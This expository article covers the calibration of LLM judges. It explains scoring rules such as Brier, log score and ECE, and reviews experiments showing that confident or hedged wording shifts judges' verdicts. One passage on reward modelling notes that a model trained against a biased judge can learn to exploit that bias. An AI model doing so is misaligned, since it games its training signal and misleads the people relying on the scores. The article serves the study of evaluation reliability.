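# Calibration of LLM judges and the effect of confident wording on their verdicts

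## How a language model judges an answer, and where confidence enters

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. It reads a question, one or more answers and a set of instructions, then returns either a grade or a choice of the better answer as its verdict. Developers turned to LLM judges because human grading is slow and costly, while older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and two good answers to an open question may have few words in common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the judging formats that later work has largely kept.

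Confidence can mean how sure an answer sounds or the probability a judge gives that its verdict is correct. An answer's tone may change the verdict even when the content stays the same, and the judge's stated probability may or may not match how often it is right.

Both matter because much now depends on the verdicts. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, names model evaluation, data filtering and reward modelling as the common uses. Evaluation is the most visible. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a public leaderboard of language models that uses judges in several tests. In one test, a judge checks 1,000 open answers against known solutions. In another, judges grade answers about long documents against 1,275 written criteria. In a third, a judge drawn from a panel of three models picks the better of two pieces of office work, and the company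 converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

Filtering data is a less visible use of a judge. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at PayPal with about 148,000 records of programmers using an AI assistant. A judge decided whether each record was coding work, and of what kind, before it could enter a new model's training data.

In reward modelling, the verdict becomes the training signal. A model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often score answers by checking them against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual substitute where no such check exists. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, an LLM judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into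 a single reward. A biased judge distorts the ranking when it is used for a leaderboard, but when it is used in training, the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the bias rewards.

### One question in three formats

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer. One example in the paper asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose one model gives that name and another gives Virgil van Dijk, a team-mate.

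In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer on its own, with or without a reference answer. With a reference, the task is nearly clerical. The judge needs no knowledge of football to see that the answer "Virgil van Dijk" differs from the reference "Wout Weghorst". The grader that Wei and colleagues built returns one of three grades, correct, incorrect or not attempted, the last for replies such as "I don't know". Under its instructions, a hedge, or phrase that expresses uncertainty, does not change the grade for a right or wrong name. An answer that names Weghorst but adds, without being sure, that van Dijk scored too counts as incorrect.

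Grading against a reference depends on the judge deferring to that reference. When the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training, the judge may grade by its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) addresses this conflict, and its grading prompt includes a notice that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to recall the match or find some other ground for deciding whether van Dijk is a plausible scorer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verdicts that a judge can read off the text from verdicts that it must derive, for example by working through a proof to check that it holds. Recalling a goalscorer also belongs with the second, harder kind, because the needed fact is not in the text. If the judge recalls the match poorly, the wording of the answer is a large part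 of what it can base its verdict on.

The instructions can make this worse. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines helpfulness, accuracy and clarity into one score from 1 to 10. An answer can be clear but false, and a single score does not show how much each quality contributed.

Pairwise judging shows the judge two answers and asks which is better, sometimes allowing a tie. This is often easier, because the judge only has to find Weghorst more likely than van Dijk. But the verdict is relative, so a judge that can't declare a tie will pick a winner even when both names are wrong. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift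 if the judge model changes.

Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, often the first. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times and otherwise call a tie. Subramanian averages the probabilities from the two orders, so if a judge gives Weghorst 0.9 when his name comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, his final probability is 0.75.

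Both formats have drawbacks when a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) explains that a pairwise verdict does not give each answer an independent score, which complicates its use as a reward. Pointwise scoring does, but the scores can be too coarse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines a training method in which a model learns from differences among the rewards for a group of sampled answers to the same query. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same grade, the model learns nothing from that group.

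Developers usually report benchmark results as the share of answers the judge marked correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates two errors that affect this share, passing a wrong answer and failing a right one. Its illustrative judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time therefore scores 60% (45 points from right answers and 15 from wrong ones), while a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

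### The answer's confidence and the judge's confidence

So far the answers have been bare names, but real answers usually include wording that conveys confidence or doubt. "It was definitely Virgil van Dijk" contains assertive wording, or phrases that express certainty. "I'm not sure, but I think it was Wout Weghorst" contains a hedge. Here the false answer sounds more certain than the true one.

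Suppose a judge labels the assertive van Dijk answer "incorrect" and gives a 95% probability that this verdict is right. That leaves the answer only a 5% chance of being true. The verdict is right, so the judge's high confidence was justified even though the answer's confident wording was not. Now suppose a judge without a reference reads "I am confident that it was Wout Weghorst" and returns "incorrect" at 90%. That answer is correct and its confident wording was justified, so the judge has assigned 90% to a wrong verdict.

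The confidence an answer expresses is separate from the judge's confidence in its verdict, but the answer's wording can affect the judge. Assertive wording might flip a verdict from "incorrect" to "correct", or it might raise the judge's confidence from 60% to 80% without changing the verdict. Counting right and wrong verdicts would not reveal the second effect.

Wording bias is a change in a judge's verdicts caused by assertive wording or hedges when the content of the answers is checkable and stays the same. Whether it is a fault depends partly on the judge's instructions. Under the SimpleQA rules, tone around a right name is irrelevant, so any shift is an error. Subramanian's rubric goes further and instructs judges not to reward a confident tone. If a rubric asked for honest expression of uncertainty, however, a hedged wrong answer could fairly score higher than an assertive wrong one.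 When a template lists clarity among its criteria, it is hard to tell how much of a penalty for hedging comes from following the instructions.

### Four ways to obtain a judge's confidence

A language model's verdict comes with a probability only if someone uses a method to obtain one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compare three such methods in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and a newer class of models offers another.

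The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt requests a verdict and a number, and the judge writes something like "B, 85%". This works with any model that produces text. But the judge generates the 85 in the same way as any other word, and Weng and colleagues describe it as a value that the model composes as text and does not compute. Nothing in the procedure ties the number to the process that produced the verdict, and the two can contradict each other. A judge choosing between two options may report 40% confidence in its choice, which implies that the other option is more likely to be right.

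Another way is to ask the judge repeatedly and count its verdicts. Language models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Tian and colleagues put each comparison to the judge ten times at a temperature of 0.7, take the majority verdict, and use its share of the ten as the confidence. If the judge picks Weghorst eight times, the confidence is 0.8. Ten verdicts allow only steps of 0.1 and take ten times as much computation as one. Agreement also measures only consistency, so a judge that learned the wrong scorer in training may give the wrong name all ten times.

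The third way skips the sampling and reads the distribution itself. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. If the judge must reply with the letter A or B, one can take the two logits $l_A$ and $l_B$ and turn them into probabilities:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{e^{l_B}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}.$$

The verdict is the letter with the higher probability, and the judge's confidence is that probability, $\max(p(A), p(B))$. Both depend only on the difference between the two logits. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, then $p(A) = 1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. With two options, the lowest possible confidence is 0.5, which means the judge favors neither letter.

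The formula leaves out every token other than A and B. If the model gave A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20 and other words the remaining 0.20, the calculation returns 0.75 for A and hides the chance that the model would have written something else. When a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, that reasoning usually commits it to one side, so the probability of the letter depends more on how firmly the letter follows from the reasoning than on how sound the reasoning was.

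Typed decision models output only probabilities. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define them by their interface: the caller supplies a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released the best-known one, Jev, in September 2026. For the football question, the caller would send the question with both answers, offer the options A and B, and receive perhaps 0.93 and 0.07. The formal definition in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) extends the formula above to any number of options. It also divides every score by a constant before taking exponentials, so a larger constant brings the probabilities closer together.

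Several open models of this type are trained on decision tasks and then read the logits of the option letters, as in the third method. Jev's internals are not public. Jev also returns a separate confidence value, calculated with an unpublished formula. Li and colleagues instead used the largest option probability, which they could obtain from every judge in their comparison.

These methods can give different numbers for the same judge and the same pair of answers, so a figure for the judge's confidence means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

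### What a verdict is checked against

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% turn out to be right. It is overconfident if fewer do. A single verdict cannot show whether a judge is calibrated, because even a calibrated judge should be wrong about one time in ten when it reports 90%. Checking calibration requires many verdicts and a ground-truth label for each, which determines whether the verdict was right.

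The most reliable labels come from questions with checkable answers. For SimpleQA, two people answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the answers matched. They still estimated that around 3% of the items were faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other. This error rate hardly matters for a judge that reports 70% confidence, but it does near the top of the scale. A judge that was always right and reported 99% each time would appear to be right only about 97% of the time, and so look slightly overconfident.

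Researchers use human labels when no answer key exists, for instance to decide which of two essays is better. These labels are less reliable than an answer key. In the votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, people agreed with one another only about four times in five. Most studies assume, without saying so, that human annotators don't disagree or that some fixed procedure has resolved their disagreement. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It can also be unclear who the annotators were. For one set of labels with undocumented annotators, Li and colleagues report the judges' agreement with the labels and avoid calling it accuracy. Labels produced by another model are even less reliable, because they inherit that model's mistakes and become outdated. Weng and colleagues found their stored labels so outdated that when two new judges agreed with each other, they usually contradicted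 the labels.

Researchers can also preserve disagreement by using the share of annotators who prefer each answer as the label. If seven people in ten prefer essay A, the majority label is A, and a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would give A a probability of 100%. Measured against the shares, the ideal probability is 70%, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. A judge that gives 70% in such cases can therefore look well calibrated against the shares but underconfident against the majority labels.

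## What scoring rules reward, and what calibration leaves out

To score a judge, an evaluator needs a formula that combines the probability and ground-truth label for every verdict. The choice of formula matters because developers use the scores to pick judges, prompts and training methods. Some formulas give a higher score to a judge that overstates its confidence, and others can give a perfect score to one that reports the same probability for every item.

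Weather forecasters faced this problem first, since a 70% chance of rain also has to be scored against a yes-or-no outcome. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), proper scoring rules began in meteorology as summaries of how well such forecasts performed.

### The Brier score, the log score and ECE

Let $x$ be the judge's confidence in a verdict, and let $y$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the two over $n$ verdicts:

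$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A judge that always assigns 50% confidence scores 0.25, whether its verdicts are right or wrong.

The log score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to 1952. In the version where lower is better, it is

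$$L(x,y) = -y\log x-(1-y)\log(1-x),$$

averaged over verdicts in the same way. The two scores differ most on confident errors. With natural logarithms, a wrong verdict costs 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%, while its Brier penalty hardly moves (0.9801 and 0.9998). At 100%, a single wrong verdict makes the log score infinite.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare several institutions' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 to 0.193, but its mean log score was infinite because it gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero probability as an unforgivable sin. Whether to penalize such mistakes infinitely matters for LLM judges because a judge that writes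 its confidence as text can easily write "100%".

Expected calibration error (ECE) describes groups of verdicts, not single ones. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. If a bin holds a quarter of all verdicts, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, it adds 0.025 to the total.

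### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Suppose the judge's true belief is that its verdict has a probability $p$ of being right, but it reports $x$. It pays $(1-x)^2$ with probability $p$ and $x^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The reported probability does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating $p$ raises the expected penalty by the square of the error. When $p=0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 0.9. The log score's expected penalty is also lowest only at $x=p$. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts Brier's remark that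 forecasters could not "game" his score.

The property matters even if an LLM judge has no motive to game its score, because developers use scores to choose between versions of a judge. If a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best Brier score, it will tend to be the one whose probabilities are closest to the truth. Developers can also train on the score directly.

Verdict accuracy does not reward a judge for reporting its exact confidence. Suppose a judge believes that answer A is better with probability 0.7, and the evaluator only checks which answer got more than half. Reports of 51%, 70% and 100% all receive the same expected score. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report never scores worse than the alternatives but other reports can score equally well. A developer who selects judges for accuracy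 puts no constraint on their confidence.

Rating a judge by how sure it sounds is worse, since the best report is then always 100%, even for a guess. Bringing in the outcome does not necessarily help. Imagine a rule that pays $x$ points for a right verdict and $1-x$ for a wrong one. It looks fair, because confidence pays off only when the verdict is right. But the expected reward is

$$px+(1-p)(1-x)=(1-p)+(2p-1)x,$$

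which rises in a straight line with $x$ whenever $p$ exceeds one half. A judge with a true belief of 60% expects 0.52 points from saying so and 0.60 from saying 100%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this rule as its example of an improper one. Once every judge has moved its reports to 0% or 100%, the rule just counts right verdicts. *Properization* (2018) derives this collapse into accuracy formally.

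### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose three judges each return 100 verdicts and get 80 right. The first gives 99% confidence every time, and the second gives 80% every time. The third gives 95% on 60 verdicts, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which 23 are right.

| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.19 |
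| Always 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Two levels | 80% | 0.126 | 0.392 | 0 |

All three judges have the same accuracy, but under both proper scoring rules the two-level judge does best and the 99% judge does worst. If the 99% judge said 50% every time instead, its Brier score would be worse (0.25), but its log score would be better (0.693).

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. Group the verdicts by stated confidence. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ verdicts with confidence $x_k$, let $a_k$ be the share of them that are right, and let $a$ be the judge's overall accuracy. Then

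$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(x_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error measures how far a judge's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Discrimination measures how well the judge separates verdicts that are likely to be right from those that are not, and better discrimination lowers the score. Base uncertainty is the score a judge would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes for forecasts in general.

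| Judge | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.036 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Always 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Two levels | 0 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.126 |

The 0.034 comes from the distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 80%: $0.6\times0.15^2+0.4\times0.225^2$.

The split also shows how much recalibration can achieve. *Calibeating* (2022) describes base uncertainty minus discrimination as the lowest Brier score possible from relabelling the forecasts. Relabelling 99% as 80% turns the 99% judge into the 80% judge, but no relabelling can turn either into the two-level judge, because both give every verdict the same number and so don't indicate which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

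The solar flare forecasts show the same trade-off in real data. On a refined version of Murphy's split, calibration error was 0.007 for the Korean forecasts and 0.034 for the Dublin forecasts, while discrimination was 0.035 and 0.052. Dublin separated flare days from quiet days better but stated worse probabilities, and its overall Brier score was slightly worse. Ideal relabelling would have given Dublin the better (lower) score, 0.159 against 0.176. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the split on teams of language models because two teams with equal Brier scores can have opposite faults.

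Unlike the base uncertainty of rain, which depends on the climate, the base uncertainty of a judge's verdicts depends on the judge's own accuracy. A judge that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has no discrimination, yet its Brier score of 0.09 is much better than the two-level judge's. Discrimination is therefore a poor basis for comparing judges of different accuracy. Total Brier scores remain comparable as long as the judges grade the same items. Gneiting and Raftery stress this condition, which matters because some sets of items are easier to predict.

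### What a low ECE can hide

The 80% judge and the two-level judge both have an ECE of zero, although only the two-level judge identifies 60 verdicts with an error rate of 5%. This is a general weakness of ECE. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the base rates can have an ECE of zero.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this weakness in an experiment. They replaced a standard image classifier's confidence on every image with one constant, the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 other images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85%. Judged by ECE and accuracy, the two numbers that many calibration papers report, the useless constant was the best method.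 But it worsened both proper scores, raising the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275 and more than doubling the log score. Chidambaram and Ge advise always reporting a proper score next to ECE.

ECE and the Brier score can also rank methods differently when nobody is trying to game either measure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to reduce its overconfidence in its own answers. One intervention lowered ECE to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Another had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so choosing by ECE would mean picking the intervention with the less accurate probabilities.

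ECE can penalise honest forecasts. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. A forecaster who reports every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least one third, because each report is unique and so is compared with a single outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. Wider bins soften the effect, but Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing varied forecasts with their average never worsens a forecaster's score on the usual calibration measures. They construct a measure that honest reports do minimise. It splits the forecasts in two at a random threshold, squares the total gap between forecasts and outcomes on each side, and averages over thresholds. In the earlier example,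 it would still give zero to both the 80% judge and the two-level judge, because it does not reward discrimination.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a judge assigns 75% confidence to 100 verdicts, of which 65 are right, and 85% confidence to another 100, of which 95 are right. With a separate bin for each group, its ECE is 0.10. With one bin from 70% to 90%, the errors cancel and its ECE is zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a warning that analysts can distort results, deliberately or not, through their choice of bins.

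By contrast, *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows that small samples inflate estimated ECE, and that the estimates for well-calibrated models are the most sensitive to sample size. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 80% confidence on each of ten verdicts, the expected gap is about ten points. With a hundred verdicts, it is about three. For these reasons, we can learn little about a judge from its ECE alone. When Tian and colleagues audited 14 judges, they also computed the Brier and log scores.

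### A calibrated judge with a wording bias

Errors that cancel out can also hide a wording bias. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers "correct", each with 80% confidence. Fifty use assertive wording, and 70% of those are right. The other fifty contain hedges, and 90% of those are right. The judge's ECE is zero because 80 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence is ten points too high on the assertive answers and ten points too low on the hedged ones.

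Suppose the same judge would give 70% to the first fifty answers and 90% to the rest if the tone were edited out. The wording has then moved each probability by ten points, but ECE does not reflect the change.

The wording effect also barely changes the Brier score, which is 0.160 for this judge and would be 0.150 without the effect. In Murphy's split, the difference counts as missing discrimination, which nobody would notice without knowing that better discrimination was possible. This loss is called grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a calibrated model can average over inputs with different true probabilities if it doesn't distinguish them. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measured the effect in image and language classifiers and found substantial differences between groups even after recalibration. In one image model, ConvNeXt, grouping loss exceeded calibration loss.

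Even a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score may matter when comparing two systems. If one system wrote all the assertive answers and another wrote all the hedged ones, their true accuracies are 70% and 90%. The judge's average probability is 80% for both, so its scores don't show the second system's twenty-point lead.

The remedy is to check calibration separately by wording. The evaluator labels each answer as assertive, hedged or plain, then compares the judge's confidence with its accuracy within each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the general form of this requirement, multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated on every group in a collection. Its motivating example is similar: a predictor that assigns everyone a probability of one half is calibrated overall but doesn't distinguish between two identifiable groups.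 *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the worst group's calibration error alongside the overall ECE. It divides each group's error by the group's size because a large error in a small group would otherwise look harmless.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to LLM judges. It defines a judge's bias on a group as the largest gap between the judge's confidence and the human preference rate in any band of confidence. Bands are needed because a judge might overrate assertive answers when it is nearly sure and underrate them when it is not, and the two errors would cancel in the group's average. The paper tests groups defined by an answer's position, its length and the family of the model that wrote it. It does not test hedging, but evaluators can apply the method to any group they can label.

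Splitting the data makes chance errors larger. If 70% of fifty assertive answers are right, the standard error of that figure is about 6.5 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be luck. With five hundred, it falls to about two points.

A gap between groups also does not prove that the wording caused it. A judge that output 80% every time without reading anything would produce exactly the numbers above, and rewriting the answers would not change its verdicts. Assertive answers might also be longer, or come more often from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its own definition describes patterns of error and does not identify what influences the judge. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the content fixed.

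### When a hedge is evidence

Being calibrated for each kind of wording does not mean ignoring the wording. Sometimes a judge should take account of it.

Suppose 60% of answers are right, and their writers hedge on 20% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 contain a hedge, and 12 of those are right. Of the other 68, 48 are right. A judge that cannot check the content should therefore give a hedged answer a 37.5% chance of being right and an unhedged one about 71%. Its Brier score would then be 0.216, where lower is better. If it gave every answer 60%, its score would be 0.240, and it would be more than 22 points too confident about the hedged answers. An instruction to disregard tone would therefore make this judge's probabilities worse.

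When a judge can see that an answer matches a reference answer, a hedge adds no information about whether the answer is right, so it should not change the verdict on correctness.

Many judges are in between, with some knowledge of the subject but no reference. In the example, a hedge is 0.4 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so it should multiply the odds that an answer is right by 0.4. If a judge's own check gives a 95% chance that the answer is right, the odds are 19 to 1, and the hedge lowers them to 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If the check gives 99.9%, the hedge lowers it only to 99.8%. The stronger the evidence from the content, the less the wording should matter. This calculation may still give the wording too much weight, because the writer's confidence and the judge's may be low for the same reason. If a question is obscure, the judge's confidence is already lower, and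 marking the answer down again for the writer's hedge counts the same doubt twice.

The factor of 0.4 is also specific to one set of writers. If a model hedges on everything or never hedges, its use of hedges gives the judge no information about which answers are correct. A judge that has learned from one model's answers how much to trust hedges may be badly wrong about another's. Hedges added at random in an experiment carry no information about correctness, so a judge that responds to them makes an error, even if the same habit would improve its probabilities on answers whose writers chose their own wording. The harm done by a judge's response to wording therefore depends not just on the size of the response, but on whether the judge could have checked the content and how the hedges got there.

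### The case for accuracy alone

Many evaluators report only accuracy, or agreement with human labels, and there is a good argument for this. A leaderboard is meant to put systems in the right order, and it ranks them by counting verdicts. If the three judges in the earlier example had returned identical verdicts, they would have produced identical leaderboards whatever confidence they stated. Even quite inaccurate verdicts can preserve the order. The illustrative judge of Lee and colleagues narrowed the gap between two models but kept the better one ahead. Reporting only accuracy also avoids the problem that different ways of obtaining a judge's confidence give different numbers.

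Work by Dimitriadis and colleagues lets us say exactly when this argument holds. Accuracy corresponds to a decision with a threshold of one half, so it is the right measure for someone who acts on every verdict and loses equally from both kinds of error. The Brier score averages over all possible thresholds with equal weight.

Other uses have other thresholds. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gains one point for a right answer, loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. The model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The same rule applies to a user who filters training data with a judge's verdicts. Suppose the user gains one point for each right verdict kept and loses nine for each wrong one, so the threshold is 90%. With the 99% judge, the user keeps all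 100 verdicts and scores $80-180=-100$. With the 80% judge, the user keeps none and scores zero. With the two-level judge, the user keeps 60, scores $57-27=30$, and can send the other 40 to a person. If the user lost only one point for each wrong verdict, the score would be 60 with any of the three judges.

Wang and colleagues tested this rule on ten models answering the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. When errors were costly, every model scored better with the rule applied to its stated confidence than when it decided for itself whether to abstain. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their ECEs ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and when confidence is that inflated, even a sensible threshold lets through too many errors.

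Labelled data can fix part of this. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate among the verdicts the judge returns, with high probability, below a limit the user chooses. An unsure judge first searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the item for a person. This scheme can work with poorly calibrated confidence, but it needs discrimination, meaning that lower confidence must go with more errors. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) recommends sending easy cases to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive judge or a human reviewer, which also requires discrimination. Calibration becomes essential when somebody reads the confidence score itself as a probability. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) warns that a regulator could not read its judge's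 raw output that way.

Stated confidence also matters when a system combines verdicts from several judges. Suppose three independent judges each prefer answer A at 80%. Each contributes odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 64 to 1. A fourth judge prefers B at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If the system weights verdicts by stated confidence, B wins, even if the fourth judge is right no more often than any of the others.

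Wording bias can also distort a leaderboard. Ranking systems by a judge's verdicts relies on the judge making similar errors on every system, and a judge with a wording bias does not. The judge that marked all 100 answers "correct" has an accuracy of 80%, but it gives a perfect score both to the assertive system that was right 70% of the time and to the hedging system that was right 90% of the time. Someone who only wants a ranking can do without the judge's confidence, but still needs its accuracy broken down by wording.

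## Experiments that change an answer's wording and keep its content

Researchers test whether tone alone changes a verdict by writing the same answer in two or more tones and showing each version to the same judge. Two versions that differ in only one respect are called a minimal pair. If they differ only in tone, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the tone. In practice, a phrase such as "I don't know" can change the content as well as the tone. The size of the effect also depends heavily on what else the judge sees.

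### Grading one answer against a reference

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, an early benchmark of this kind. Its question-answering part has 2,000 answers to short factual questions from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o made two new versions of each answer, one with an assertive phrase added and one with a hedge. It drew on the 20 assertive expressions and 20 hedges that language models use most, weighted by how often they use them, so "I am confident" and "I'm not sure" came up most often. Five judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and answered yes or no when asked if that version was correct.

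The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

All five judges accepted plain answers most often, answers with assertive phrases such as "I am confident" slightly less often, and hedged answers least often. The order was much the same for New Bing's answers, but the drops were smaller. GPT-4o's acceptance of New Bing's correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3% when they were hedged. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured hedges, but its main table swaps that judge's figures for right and wrong answers. The values above come from the breakdown by question set.

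Hedges also led the judges to reject more of the wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 88.6% when they contained a hedge. For Llama-3-8B, the figure rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. A hedge therefore made these judges more likely to reject an answer, whether or not it was right. Because most of the answers were right, GPT-4o's overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from about 91% to 76% when right and wrong answers were weighted by their shares of the benchmark.

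Some of the hedges arguably gave the judge a reason to reject the answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" make up just over a fifth of the hedges by frequency. Under the SimpleQA rules, a bare "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A judge that rejects "I don't know, but it was Wout Weghorst" may be reacting to a contradiction rather than to a modest tone.

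A later experiment found no such penalty. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of 320 short factual questions, and worded each answer both directly and with hedges such as "I think" or "probably". They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, which gave 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which always had the reference answer.

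In Datta and Baitalik's 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the correct direct answers (19 of 20) but only 60% of the correct hedged ones (12 of 20), which seemed to confirm the EMBER result. When they read through the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and ran the full benchmark, where the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in 5,120 gradings, seven of them because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon.

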